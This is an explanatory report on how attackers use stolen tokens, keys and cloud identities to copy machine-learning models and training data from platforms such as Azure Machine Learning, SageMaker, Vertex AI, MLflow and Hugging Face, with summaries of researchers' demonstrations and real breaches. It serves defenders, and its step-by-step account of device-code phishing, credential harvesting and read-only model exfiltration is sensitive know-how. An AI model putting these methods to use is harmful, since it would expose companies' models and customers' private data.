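# Attacks on machine-learning platforms with stolen credentials: tokens, service principals, managed identities and model theft

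## What do machine-learning platforms consist of, and how do they decide who may do what?

An MLOps (machine-learning operations) platform is a system on which an organisation prepares data and trains, stores, deploys and monitors machine-learning models. The big cloud companies each sell one. Microsoft has Azure Machine Learning, Amazon Web Services (AWS) has SageMaker AI, and Google has Vertex AI, which it now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. MLflow, an open-source program that many organisations run themselves, provides some of the same functions. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets and offers AI-as-a-service, which lets customers run models or jobs on the provider's machines.

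Machine-learning platforms hold model weights, training data and expensive computing time, all of which are worth stealing. The weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are often the most valuable, because anyone who has them and the model's architecture can run the model without paying to train it. The training data may include medical or financial records. An intruder with a valid stolen credential can try to copy the models and data, run models at the victim's expense, or take over the identities that the platform itself uses, some of which keep working after the victim changes a password.

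### One model's path from data to deployment

Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, divide a model's life into five phases: design (mostly collecting and cleaning data), development, testing, deployment and management. For example, a bank might want a model to flag fraudulent card payments. Its data scientist starts in a notebook, a web page for writing code, running it and seeing the results. The code runs on a cloud machine that is part of the platform's compute, the machines that the bank rents singly for notebooks or in clusters for training. When the data scientist submits a training job, the platform starts machines in the cluster, gives them the training script and connects them to the data.

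The payment records are stored elsewhere. On Azure, a team works in a workspace, which stores no data of its own, according to Microsoft's *Identify Azure Machine Learning resources*. It holds references to storage services, whose connection details are kept in a key vault, a separate service for secrets. The workspace does keep a history of every job, which Microsoft says includes logs, metrics, output and a snapshot of the scripts. Someone who can read only the workspace may therefore learn a good deal about how the bank built its model without opening any payment records.

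In Microsoft's *How Azure Machine Learning works*, a trained model is one or more binary files plus metadata, and registering it gives it a name and a version. The files go into artifact storage, the cloud storage that also holds scripts and training outputs. The name and version go into the model registry, a catalogue that does not hold the files. The registry and the files can have separate permissions, so restricting access to one does not necessarily restrict access to the other.

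The last component is the serving endpoint, a network address that receives a card payment's details and returns the model's verdict. The bank's payment system may call the endpoint at any time, but it receives only verdicts, not the model's weights. When fraud patterns change, the bank retrains the model, often automatically. AWS's white paper *Permissions management*, now kept for historical reference, describes such an arrangement, in which a scheduler triggers the training pipeline, the pipeline assumes its own role to train the model, and the finished model goes into the registry.

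### Who is calling, and what may they do?

Azure Machine Learning mostly uses Microsoft Entra ID, the company's directory of accounts, to authenticate callers (establish who they are) and role-based access control to authorise them (decide what they may do). Under this system, an administrator assigns an identity a role, which is a named bundle of permissions, over a particular resource. Microsoft's *Set up authentication for Azure Machine Learning resources and workflows* describes, for example, an administrator who may create a computing machine but not use it, and a data scientist who may use it but not create or delete it.

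Google Cloud administrators likewise grant roles over a whole project or a single resource. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* recommends custom roles because the predefined ones often contain more permissions than users need. (IAM stands for identity and access management, the name both Google and AWS use for their permission systems.) A custom role can contain a single permission, such as calling one endpoint for predictions. A thief who stole an account with only that role could query the bank's fraud model but could not replace it, delete it or redirect its traffic.

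Cloud companies also separate the control plane from the data plane. Control-plane operations manage resources, for example by creating a storage account, resizing a cluster or deleting an endpoint. Data-plane operations read or write what the resources contain. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services* lists the roles that a workspace's identity needs when the customer supplies that identity. Two of them are for storage, one for managing the account and another for the files inside it. The second is optional and is used to show data previews in the web interface.

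Several Azure workspaces can share one storage account. A setting called data isolation restricts each workspace's identity to that workspace's own containers. Azure leaves this setting off by default for standalone workspaces, and an administrator can turn it on only while creating the workspace.

### People and software as account holders

People in many roles may need some access to a machine-learning platform. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists eight roles, from the business stakeholder to the engineer who handles security incidents. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) shows nineteen, including data engineers, prompt engineers, network administrators and product managers. Not all of them need access to the model, and each account that has it is another one an attacker could steal.

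Software also needs accounts, which Microsoft calls "workload identities". The three large clouds have built them so differently that the vocabulary is confusing.

On Azure the basic form is the service principal, an application's identity in the Entra directory. The bank's nightly retraining script might sign in as one, using a password. Microsoft warns that the password may end up stored in the script itself, so it tells customers to grant a service principal as little access as possible. Yet the example in the same article creates a service principal with the broad Contributor role over an entire subscription. Microsoft adds that production systems should get the minimum, but people copy examples from documentation, so this advice may often go unfollowed.

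Microsoft's *How managed identities for Azure resources work with Azure virtual machines* calls managed identities "service principals of a special type", usable only with Azure resources. Azure holds and renews their secrets, so the customer has no password to manage. A system-assigned managed identity belongs to one resource and is deleted with it. A user-assigned one exists independently, and several machines can share it, so an attacker who compromises any of them can use the same permissions.

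On AWS, a SageMaker notebook or job runs with the permissions of an execution role, which nobody logs in to with a password. The role's trust policy must allow the SageMaker service to assume it, and the user who starts the job needs separate permission to pass the role to the service. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, a job reads its training data with the permissions of the role named in the request, regardless of the user's own permissions.

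The older AWS white paper describes how a data scientist signs in through the company's own login system and takes on a user role, which may allow little more than opening the notebook environment. The notebook then runs with the execution role. When the data scientist launches a training job from it, the notebook passes a role, by default its own execution role, to the training service, which starts a new session of that role for the job. According to AWS, the execution role is "often the broadest in terms of the allowed permissions", because many customers use a single role for training, data processing and hosting. A data scientist whose user role allows very little can therefore have far broader permissions inside the notebook.

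What else the execution role may do depends on the policy that the customer attaches. The console automatically attaches a ready-made policy to each new role, with permissions that AWS calls "fairly broad". In Amazon's storage service, this policy allows work on files only if the name of the file or its bucket (a storage container) includes certain words, such as "sagemaker". But it also lets the role list every bucket in the account and the names of the files inside, which doesn't give an attacker the files' contents but helps them find data to steal.

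Google calls an identity that software uses a service account. A service agent is a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its own services can act in a customer's project. By default, training code runs as one of these agents, which Google Cloud says has access to file storage and to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The container that serves predictions runs as a much more limited default account, which can read the model's files but should not be relied on for other access. Customers can attach a custom service account to restrict access during training or expand it for serving. Even then, the service agent reads and writes the data for large batches of predictions.

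| | Azure Machine Learning | AWS SageMaker AI | Google Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main machine identity | Service principal | Execution role | Service account |
| Form that needs no secret in the customer's code | Managed identity | Execution role, which the service assumes | Service account attached to the job, or a service agent |
| What the platform itself acts as | The workspace's managed identity | The SageMaker service, using the execution role | Service agents |
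| What a training job uses by default to reach data | Credentials saved with the datastore; failing those, the compute's managed identity | The execution role named in the request | The Custom Code Service Agent |
| What a serving endpoint runs as | The endpoint's own managed identity, fixed at creation | The role passed when the customer creates the model | A narrow Google-managed account, or a custom service account |

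AWS documents also use the phrase "service principal", but to mean an AWS service that can make calls on a user's behalf. This report always uses the phrase in its Azure sense.

### Tokens and keys

Callers usually prove their identity to a service with an access token, a time-limited string, because sending a password with every request would expose it each time. The sign-in system issues the token after checking a password, a second factor or a certificate, and the caller attaches the token to each request. Tokens usually last an hour. Google Cloud's *Token types* gives one hour for a user's access token, and the sample token in Microsoft's *How to use managed identities for Azure resources on an Azure VM* expires in 3,599 seconds.

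Most of these are bearer tokens, which give access to whoever holds them. The service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for that service, but not that the sender is the person or machine that first received it, so a copy works as well as the original. A second factor does little to stop someone using a stolen token, because the sign-in system checks it before issuing the token.

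However, Google can tie some tokens to an additional credential, so that the string alone is not enough. It can also revoke some types early, while others stay valid until they expire. If a stolen token cannot be revoked, a defender has to wait for its one-hour lifetime to end or reduce the permissions of the identity behind it.

Access tokens last only about an hour, so to spare users from signing in repeatedly, the sign-in system also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived string used only to fetch new access tokens. The blog post *Dealing with credentials when using the Google Cloud client libraries (.NET edition)* (2019) describes how one of Google's libraries supplies its stored access token until that is about to expire, then uses the refresh token to get another. *Google OAuth Refresh Token*, documentation from the identity-management software company SailPoint, stresses that this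 doesn't involve the user after the first authorisation. A refresh token is therefore more useful to a thief than an access token. Administrators can shorten its life. *Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that the limit a company sets on Google Cloud sessions, which can be as low as one hour, also applies to refresh tokens for Google Cloud services.

Machine identities often get no refresh token. Azure's managed identities do not use them, and neither does service account impersonation in Google Cloud, where one identity has permission to request tokens for another. When an impersonation token expires, the caller repeats the procedure to get a new one, according to Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account*. In both cases, continued access depends on being able to request new tokens. Google Cloud also describes service account keys, which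 are private keys that customers can create and software can exchange for access tokens. An attacker with a stolen copy of a key can get tokens from anywhere, unless the customer has restricted where requests may come from.

An API key skips the exchange. It is a secret string that the user generates once, typically on a settings page, and that the software then sends with each request. It generally works until somebody deletes or replaces it. In one scenario from Hawkins and Thompson, an API key for BigML, a smaller commercial platform, is exposed in a public code repository. The key alone gives access to the organisation's private datasets.

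A request made with a token must be allowed by both the token's scope and the permissions of the identity behind it. The scope limits which services the token works on, and the service checks the identity's permissions when the request arrives. An earlier edition of Google Cloud's *Token types* gives Google's standard advice, which is to request one scope that covers every Google Cloud service and use IAM roles for finer control. That is sensible for developers, who would otherwise have to manage dozens of scopes. But it means that the scope hardly restrains a thief, who can use a stolen token to do whatever the victim's roles allow.

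Azure's tokens are narrower. Each token request names a target service, and that name becomes part of the token, so a token for storage cannot be used on the control plane. This limits a thief who has only the token, but it helps much less if the thief can run code on the machine that requested it, because that code can request tokens for other services.

### How a training job gets a token without a password

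The bank's training job has to prove its identity to the storage service before it can read the payment records, and the bank does not want a password in the script. The answer is the metadata service, an internal cloud service from which code on a machine can obtain tokens for the identity attached to that machine. Microsoft documents the sequence for an ordinary virtual machine, and a training job with a managed identity obtains its tokens on the same principle:

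1. An administrator switches on a managed identity for the machine. Azure creates a matching service principal in the Entra directory.
2. Azure issues a certificate to the new identity and gives the metadata service both the certificate and the identity's ID.
3. The administrator grants the identity a role, for instance permission to read one storage account.
4. The job starts, and its code requests a token from the metadata service, naming storage as the target. It sends no password.
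5. If the platform still has a valid token in its cache, the code gets that one. Otherwise Azure presents the ID and certificate to Entra, and Entra returns a new token.
6. The code sends the token to the storage service, which checks the token and the identity's role and releases the data.

The job never has access to the certificate. An early version of the system kept it inside the virtual machine, but Microsoft's *Azure AD Managed Service Identity updates* reports that it moved to the host, the physical computer underneath. Google's version is much the same from the job's side, as a metadata server gives code on a machine tokens for the attached service account.

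Managed identities solve an old and very common problem. Programmers used to paste passwords into scripts, which went into shared folders and code repositories, and the passwords stayed valid for years. With a managed identity, the script contains no secret to leak. Microsoft's *What are managed identities for Azure resources?* presents relief from handling such secrets as the whole point of the feature.

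The metadata service checks which machine a request comes from, but not which program or person made it. Microsoft warns that "all code/scripts running on a virtual machine" can obtain tokens for any managed identity available on it. That includes the bank's training script, a library that the script downloads, and anything an intruder starts there. Azure requires a special header in each request to guard against server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a program on the machine into fetching an internal address. But code already running on the machine can add the header.

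This matters more on a machine-learning platform than on most systems, because the platform exists to run other people's code. For private data, Microsoft describes a setup in which an administrator gives the compute's managed identity permission to read the data and gives the data scientists none. Our data scientist then cannot open the payment records directly, but can write a job that reads them. This setup stops casual browsing, but it does not by itself stop the data scientist, or an intruder with the data scientist's login, from writing a job that copies the data.

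On Azure, a job can instead read storage as the person who submitted it. That person's own permissions then apply, and the storage logs record their identity. But the submitter has to choose this for each job, and if the datastore has a saved credential, such as an account key, the platform uses that instead. Other workspace users with sufficient permissions can also retrieve saved credentials from the key vault.

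### An intruder who already holds something valid

Hawkins and Thompson work for X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks companies' systems at their request, so IBM has a commercial interest in the subject. Their research assumes that the attacker already has valid credentials and examines what those credentials give access to. Besides the BigML key, their scenarios use an access token that a data scientist gives up in a phishing attack, which gives access to Azure Machine Learning, and tokens copied from an engineer's workstation, which give access to Vertex AI. These scenarios are researchers' demonstrations, not records of real intrusions. Hawkins and Thompson also released a tool that lists and downloads models and datasets on the three platforms through the interfaces available to every legitimate user.

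This report adopts the same threat model. The intruder holds a person's token, a service principal's password or an API key, or can run code on a machine with an identity attached. This excludes attacks that needed no credential, such as the ShadowRay campaign, in which, Patel and colleagues report, weak authentication let outsiders seize computing resources. Most of the attacks covered here need no software flaw, because the platform is working as designed when it checks the token, finds it genuine, looks up the role and carries out the request. No patch fixes that, and how far the intruder gets depends largely on what the stolen identity was allowed to do.

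## How do attackers obtain valid credentials?

Attackers rarely need to break a machine-learning platform's login system, because they can often get working credentials more easily elsewhere. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* lists common sources, including shared folders, internal wikis, workstations, public code repositories, old data breaches and phishing. Hawkins and other X-Force Red testers carried out the attacks in the article during authorised tests for clients.

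Machine-learning work produces many stray credentials. One project may connect a notebook to a data store, an experiment tracker, a model registry and an outside model provider, and each connection needs its own token or key. Much of the code is also experimental, and people take less care with code they expect to throw away.

### Phishing with a device code

One of Hawkins's scenarios begins with device-code phishing against a data scientist. Device codes let people sign in on machines where typing a password is awkward, such as a television or a remote server. The machine displays a short code, which the user enters on a sign-in page on a phone or laptop before logging in there. The sign-in system then sends an access token to the machine that requested the code.

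In the phishing version, the attacker's machine requests the code, and the attacker persuades the victim to enter it on the company's genuine sign-in page. There is no fake website to notice, and the token goes to the attacker. In Hawkins's scenario, the token gives the attacker a data scientist's access to Azure Machine Learning. Data scientists often work on remote machines that have no browser, so a request to enter a code may not seem odd to them.

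Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop this, because the victim completes the second check too. It also doesn't stop an attacker who copies a token after an ordinary login, because the services that later receive the token normally check only the token. If the attacker also gets a refresh token, they may be able to get new access tokens without another prompt. API keys usually involve no second factor, since programs use them when nobody is there to approve a login. A second factor is still worth having, because it stops many thieves who have only a password.

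### Notebooks, repositories and workstations

Someone may paste a key into a notebook to test a connection, then save the notebook, share it with colleagues and copy it for the next project. In another of Hawkins's scenarios, an attacker gets into a company by phishing and takes Azure Machine Learning credentials from a data scientist's workstation. The attacker uses them to open a notebook that contains the credentials for the company's MLflow server in plain text, and so doesn't need to attack MLflow itself.

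Training code usually ends up in a repository, along with any keys that people have pasted into it. Two of the scenarios start with AWS keys in an organisation's public GitHub or GitLab account, and another starts with a repository access token that somebody left in a shared folder. The owner of an exposed key has to revoke it, because deleting it from the current version of the code leaves it in earlier versions, and other people may have copies.

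The cloud companies' command-line tools save tokens in files on engineers' workstations so that engineers don't have to sign in for every command. Malware running under an engineer's account can usually read those files. Hawkins and Thompson's Vertex AI scenario relies on tokens copied this way. Machine-learning engineers install many software packages from public sources, any of which could contain such malware.

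### Environment variables on training machines

Developers keep secrets out of their code by storing them in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. This is better than pasting secrets into the code, but all the code in the program can still read them, including any library it loads. Hawkins reports that the variables on cloud training machines frequently include credentials for MLflow servers or company data lakes (large central stores of data). An intruder who can run code on one training machine may therefore gain access to much more than that machine's own identity allows.

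Microsoft's own software has had similar problems. In 2023, Azure Machine Learning logged credentials in clear text because of a flaw, CVE-2023-23382, that Microsoft has since fixed. In *You Can't See Me*, part of a series of laboratory studies for the security company Trend Micro, Surana and Fiser recall finding a storage account's access key in clear text. The key was in a settings file on a compute instance, the machine on which a data scientist runs notebooks. The storage account holds the workspace's models, datasets, scripts and logs.

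By the time of this later study, the machine received the storage key in encrypted form, but a settings file on the same machine held the values needed to decrypt it, so the encryption gave little protection against someone who already controlled the machine. Surana and Fiser could also copy a certificate and private key from the machine and use them elsewhere to fetch the storage key, even after the owner had replaced it. Microsoft rated the problem low severity and confirmed that it had patched it as of January 2024.

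### Leaked secrets on model hubs

Programs write logs to help developers find faults, but careless logging can also record secrets. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese security company QI-ANXIN, looked for such leaks on three model hubs. These are sites where people publish models and the applications that run them. Between September 2024 and December 2025, they collected data on 972,546 public applications: 938,602 on Hugging Face, 25,340 on Replicate and 8,604 on ModelScope.

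Hugging Face showed the button for an application's runtime logs only to its developer, but the interface behind the button let any Hugging Face user read the logs of any public application. On Replicate, anyone with a job's 26-character random identifier could read its log. The identifiers are practically impossible to guess, so this mainly exposed logs that developers had shared. ModelScope let only administrators read logs. Unlike GitHub's build service, none of the three reliably blanked out secrets in logs, although Hugging Face did hide its own tokens.

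These logs could leak a secret even if the developer had followed the platform's advice to enter it on a settings page and refer to it by name in the code. The researchers' software flagged 936 applications that seemed to write such secrets to their logs. The researchers checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. If the rest are similar, about 175 of the roughly 133,000 Hugging Face applications that use secrets were leaking them.

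That is a small share, but the leaked secrets included keys for language models, cloud tokens and database passwords. The count may be slightly low, because some applications log a key only when a request fails, and the researchers treated these as false alarms. On Replicate, they confirmed no leaks among the 3,772 applications whose logs they could read.

Users' secrets leaked as well as developers'. Another 138 applications logged credentials that users had typed in, such as OpenAI API keys.

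Secrets written directly into code were a much bigger problem. Gu and colleagues found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 applications, some in the source code and others in container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Hugging Face scans for exposed secrets but had missed many of these. One token, which belonged to Replicate's official Hugging Face account, was in the container images of an official Replicate application and 76 other applications. Scanners recognise tokens by their form, so some of the 3,418 may no longer work.

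An attacker could also obtain a valid token before the victim had opened an account. Hugging Face let people reuse the names of deleted accounts, and its access tokens for private applications lasted 24 hours even if the account was deleted. An attacker could register an account name that a company was likely to choose, create a private application with a name the company was likely to use, get a token for it, and then delete the account and application. If the company took both names while the token was still valid, the attacker could use it to access the company's private application. The attacker would have to guess both names. About half of the organisations' accounts on Hugging Face had the same name as a GitHub organisation, but fewer than 5% of those accounts' applications shared a name with one of the organisation's GitHub repositories. The researchers tested this attack only on their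 own accounts.

Hugging Face fixed several of the problems the researchers reported and paid them $2,369. But the log exposure remained unfixed at the time of writing, so the researchers left it out of the 643 warnings they emailed to developers. The paper describes no fixes by Replicate or ModelScope.

Hugging Face has also had real intrusions. In 2024 it detected unauthorised access that exposed several users' secrets, and a separate section below covers a breach in July 2026.

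### Gateways that hold many keys

A company that uses models from several providers can run an AI gateway, such as the open-source LiteLLM, instead of giving every program a key for each provider. A program sends its request to the gateway with an internal key, and the gateway checks that key, adds the right provider's key and forwards the request. The company can also set spending limits in one place. But the gateway has to store all the providers' keys in a form it can use, so an intruder who takes it over may get every one of them. The gateway may also have a cloud identity with further permissions.

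*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft investigated on three systems: a LiteLLM gateway; RAGFlow, which lets language models answer questions from an organisation's documents; and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. The attackers got in by different routes but had much the same aims, which were to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the computing power. Microsoft sells products that detect such attacks, and three cases cannot show how common they are.

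Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, set up decoy servers and recorded live attacks on LiteLLM, some of which involved credential theft, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026). The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports Wiz's finding that 294 of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways accepted an example administrator key. Anyone who tried that key could obtain the providers' keys, and in Wiz's tests it also provided a route to cloud permissions.

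In October 2026, an attacker targeted LiteLLM's users by releasing a version of the software that stole credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of its internal tools. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, the attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories, then released the malicious version.

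The malicious version of LiteLLM was available for about two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but the number of victims is probably lower because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), found that the malware used Python startup hooks, which run code whenever Python starts, so it could run on a machine even when nobody was using LiteLLM.

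### The React2Keys campaign

The largest recent theft of credentials was from ordinary web servers. *React2Keys*, published by the security company CloudSEK on November 30, 2026, describes an AI-assisted campaign that stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. CloudSEK links the campaign to more than 400 organisations. The attacker used React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software that lets an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The flaw was about a year old, but the servers' owners had not installed the fix.

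ThreatRoundup's summary of the findings, *React2Keys* (2026), counts the 19,000 victims as individual servers and dates the main run to November 9–19. Once inside a server, the attacker's software collected environment variables, saved cloud credentials and Kubernetes service account tokens. It also obtained temporary AWS and Azure credentials from metadata services and searched the victims' code repositories for more secrets. It then ranked the keys by value and tested them on the live services. The attacker used some stolen tokens to run AI models at the victims' expense and used stolen cloud accounts to scan for more targets.

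CloudSEK had unusually direct evidence, because the company got into the attacker's systems and recovered a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data. But it sells monitoring for leaked credentials, and both ThreatRoundup and Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, rely on its figures. The total includes database, payment and cryptocurrency credentials, so only part of it concerns AI or cloud platforms.

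Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, had described an earlier automated campaign that used the same flaw to steal credentials from at least 766 servers. That attacker had a web dashboard with statistics on the stolen credentials.

Patching a server closes the original way in but does not revoke the stolen credentials. The React2Keys attacker also added a login key to compromised servers, and that key still works after the patch. ThreatRoundup advises owners to remove unrecognised login keys and replace every secret the server could read.

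## How are models and training data taken with a stolen login?

An attacker with a working credential can copy a model by using the same functions that a data scientist uses to fetch one. The details differ between platforms, but the sequence is much the same:

1. The attacker sends a harmless request to see whether the platform still accepts the credential.
2. The attacker lists the workspaces or projects that the credential can open, then the models and datasets in each.
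3. The attacker reads the record of a promising model to find out where its files are.
4. The attacker downloads the files, or uses an export function to copy them somewhere else and downloads them from there.

A data scientist joining a new project might do all of this too. The requests come from a real employee's account and leave ordinary records of listing and reading. The combination might look odd, for example if one account lists every model and then downloads several of them from an unfamiliar address. A later section covers how well defenders can detect that.

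The model registry doesn't hold the model files, which are kept in artifact storage. Hawkins's conference slides show how to get from a registry entry to the files on three platforms. In MLflow, the entry points to an experiment run, and in SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning, it points to a training job. The run or job then leads to the files. Artifact storage contains the output of every training run, including the failures, while the registry typically lists only the best models, so a thief can use the registry to choose what to steal. Without it, they could still copy whatever the credential can read in storage and sort through it later.

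### The two X-Force Red studies

X-Force Red published two studies in 2025 on the theft of models and training data with stolen credentials. The first, in January, covered Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Vertex AI. In it, Hawkins and Thompson wrote that no public security research had yet covered such attacks on MLOps platforms. The second, in June, added theft from SageMaker and MLflow.

| Platform | Starting credential | Source of the credential | What the testers copied |
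|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Access token | Device-code phishing of a data scientist | Models |
| BigML | API key | Public code repository | Private datasets |
| Vertex AI | Access tokens | A machine-learning engineer's workstation | Models |
| MLflow | Username and password | A notebook in Azure Machine Learning | A registered model with all its files |
| SageMaker | AWS keys | The organisation's public GitLab account | A registered model with all its files |

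In the Vertex AI and MLflow scenarios, the attacker first gets into the company's network by phishing. They then gain greater privileges in Active Directory, which manages accounts on many corporate networks, and use them to reach the workstation of someone who works on models. An intruder who broke in for another reason could come across the models in the same way.

The first study describes how an attack could start and demonstrates the rest with its team's own tool. The scenarios in the second come from its team's tests for clients, so the attacks presumably worked on real companies' systems as well as in a laboratory. But Hawkins names no clients and doesn't report how many the team tested or how often the attacks failed. The studies are good evidence that the method works, but they provide almost no evidence of how common the problem is.

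Patel and colleagues, who cite the first study in their survey, describe the platforms as "vulnerable" to attackers with valid credentials. But the vendors can hardly remove the functions the testers used, because a platform that didn't let users download their own models would be hard to sell.

### Why read-only access is enough

The SageMaker scenario needed the least permission. The stolen keys belonged to an account that could read but not change anything in SageMaker or S3, Amazon's storage service. Hawkins gives the minimum as two of AWS's ready-made read-only policies, one for each service.

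The SageMaker policy let the testers list the models and read each one's record, which includes the location of its files. The S3 policy let them download those files, which they then unpacked on their own machine. The theft didn't alter or interrupt anything, so no service failure would alert a victim. The only traces were requests to list the models, describe one and read its files.

Read-only access prevents the accidents that administrators worry about most, because someone who has it can't delete the training data, overwrite a model or run up a large computing bill. In many systems, though not all, this makes it sensible to give to auditors, monitoring tools and new employees.

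A stolen login with read-only access to a bank's fraud model is enough to take the model, because reading a file from cloud storage means receiving a copy of it. The storage service has no control over what the caller does with that copy. Read-only access just prevents the caller from changing or deleting the original.

The S3 policy is the more dangerous of the two. Someone who can read only SageMaker's records learns which models exist, when they were made and where their files are, but can't open the files. Taking them requires permission to read S3. AWS's ready-made policy for that applies to every bucket in the account, so it may well expose the training data too. A company can let people see the records without giving them the files, but only if it decides on each permission separately.

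If the account can also write to S3, the attacker can replace the model's files as well as copy them. A later section covers replacement.

### How the platforms differ

A thief can use MLflow to get files that they have no permission to read directly. The testers logged in with only an MLflow username and password. MLflow may keep its model files in S3, but the server can fetch them with its own access and send them to the user. A company that carefully restricts its S3 buckets could still lose its models through an MLflow server that is allowed to read them.

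On Azure, an attacker with a data scientist's token first lists the workspaces in each subscription, then the models in each workspace. Surana (2023) points out in *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats* that the file share in the workspace's storage account accepts only the account's access key as a password. Anyone with the key can go straight to storage without any role in the workspace, and the key identifies the account rather than a person. The storage key leaks described in the previous section are therefore more serious than they may have seemed.

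The X-Force tool uses Vertex AI's export function to copy the model to a Google Cloud storage location that the stolen credential can access, then downloads the files from there. This leaves more evidence than a simple download, because the export creates a record and a second copy of the model, which remains at least until the thief deletes it. Google has a separate permission for exporting models, which the owner can restrict, but this may not help if the stolen credential also gives read access to the bucket that holds the model's original files.

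BigML's API keys never expire, so a thief could still be using a leaked one years later. Hawkins and Thompson recommend using the alternative keys that BigML lets customers create with narrower permissions. The usual AWS access keys also keep working until their owner deactivates them. The tokens in the Azure and Vertex AI scenarios normally last about an hour, but an hour is enough to download most models. A fraud model may take up only a few megabytes, though the largest language models can run to hundreds of gigabytes.

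### What a thief gains

A thief can sell a stolen model, fine-tune it into a competing product, or run it without paying to train it. Hawkins and Thompson give the example of a model that predicts commodity futures prices, which a thief could use for trading. A thief could also demand money not to publish the model, or publish a copy with hidden malicious behaviour added.

A stolen model can be dangerous even to a company that doesn't mind a competitor having it, because the weights can help someone attack the system that uses them. A thief with a copy of the bank's fraud model could test thousands of versions of a fraudulent payment on their own computer until one passed, and the bank would see none of the attempts. The case study *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes a similar attack, carried out as an authorised exercise by a red team (testers who play the part of attackers).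 The team got in with a valid account and copied the model file and its training data. They then worked out offline which inputs would fool the model and used an exposed interface to reach the deployed model.

A thief who can only query a model has a harder job, because they have to build an imitation from its answers. The next section covers this method.

Companies often fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one. The result may be an adapter, a small set of extra weights that holds what the model learned during fine-tuning. If the original model is free to download, a thief only has to steal the adapter, which may contain most of what the company paid for. The adapter is usually a small fraction of the full model's size, so downloading it is quicker and less conspicuous. If the original model is kept private on its owner's machines, the adapter is much less useful without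 it.

The files stored with a model can also be valuable, because they may reveal how the company trained the model and what approaches it tried first. Hawkins adds that stolen files sometimes contain passwords for other systems.

Losing training data is often more harmful than losing the model, because it can hurt people outside the company. A bank can retrain a stolen fraud model, but it can't undo the exposure of its customers' financial histories. Thieves can use the data to train their own model, look for weaknesses in the victim's, or extort the victim. Some organisations also connect language models to their internal documents, which gives a thief those documents to search as well. Data for coding assistants may contain working credentials, which a thief can use to steal more.

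### Real thefts

In October 2026, an intruder got into Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's two notices. On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It said in its first notice that the intruder had reached environment variables, including API keys and tokens, in some customers' evaluation jobs. At the time, Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets.

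In its second notice, on November 9, Fireworks reported that the attacker had also reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts. By then it had brought in Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

A second intrusion took place on October 24, when an attacker used a breach at an outside cloud provider to get into Fireworks's development machines. The breach exposed tens of thousands of files, some of which contained additional customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story.

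Only the first intrusion is known to have relied on misused credentials, so it matters which one exposed the weights. Bloomberg's story attributes the exposure of the "incomplete models" to the first. 杨 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, gives a single list of exposed data for both intrusions. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the second as exposing datasets and "other AI-related data". The most likely reading is that misused credentials gave the attacker access to some weights, but the second intrusion may have exposed some as well.

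The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the attacker got only some of a finished model's files, which probably wouldn't run without the rest, or a copy saved partway through training, which might work fairly well. None of these accounts reports that anybody has used, sold or published the weights.

The attacker may have wanted API keys and tokens more than model weights. Fireworks links the October 6 intrusion to a criminal group that practises LLMjacking, which means running language models on a victim's account with stolen credentials. Such groups make money by reselling access to models, so keys and tokens are more useful to them than half-trained models. Fireworks has not disclosed how its internal credentials were first compromised. Because those credentials belonged to Fireworks, customers could not have protected themselves with stronger passwords.

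According to 杨, part of Fireworks' response was to temporarily disable customers' uploads and downloads of datasets for training and for large batches of requests. This inconvenienced honest customers but removed one ordinary route by which a thief could take data.

The loss of data is better documented than the loss of weights, because three of Fireworks's customers have described what happened to them:

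- Uber reported that an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials on October 7 to read driver's licence data. The data was in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts didn't go off. Uber cut the connection two days later, after the vendor warned it.
- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, found that the exposed data included transcripts of customers' chats with its AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) puts the number of affected workspaces at under 1% and reports that most of the affected transcripts carried no label of who wrote them. Notion still advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.
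- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket. The bucket contained records of its coding agents' work, and somebody had failed to remove credentials from them.

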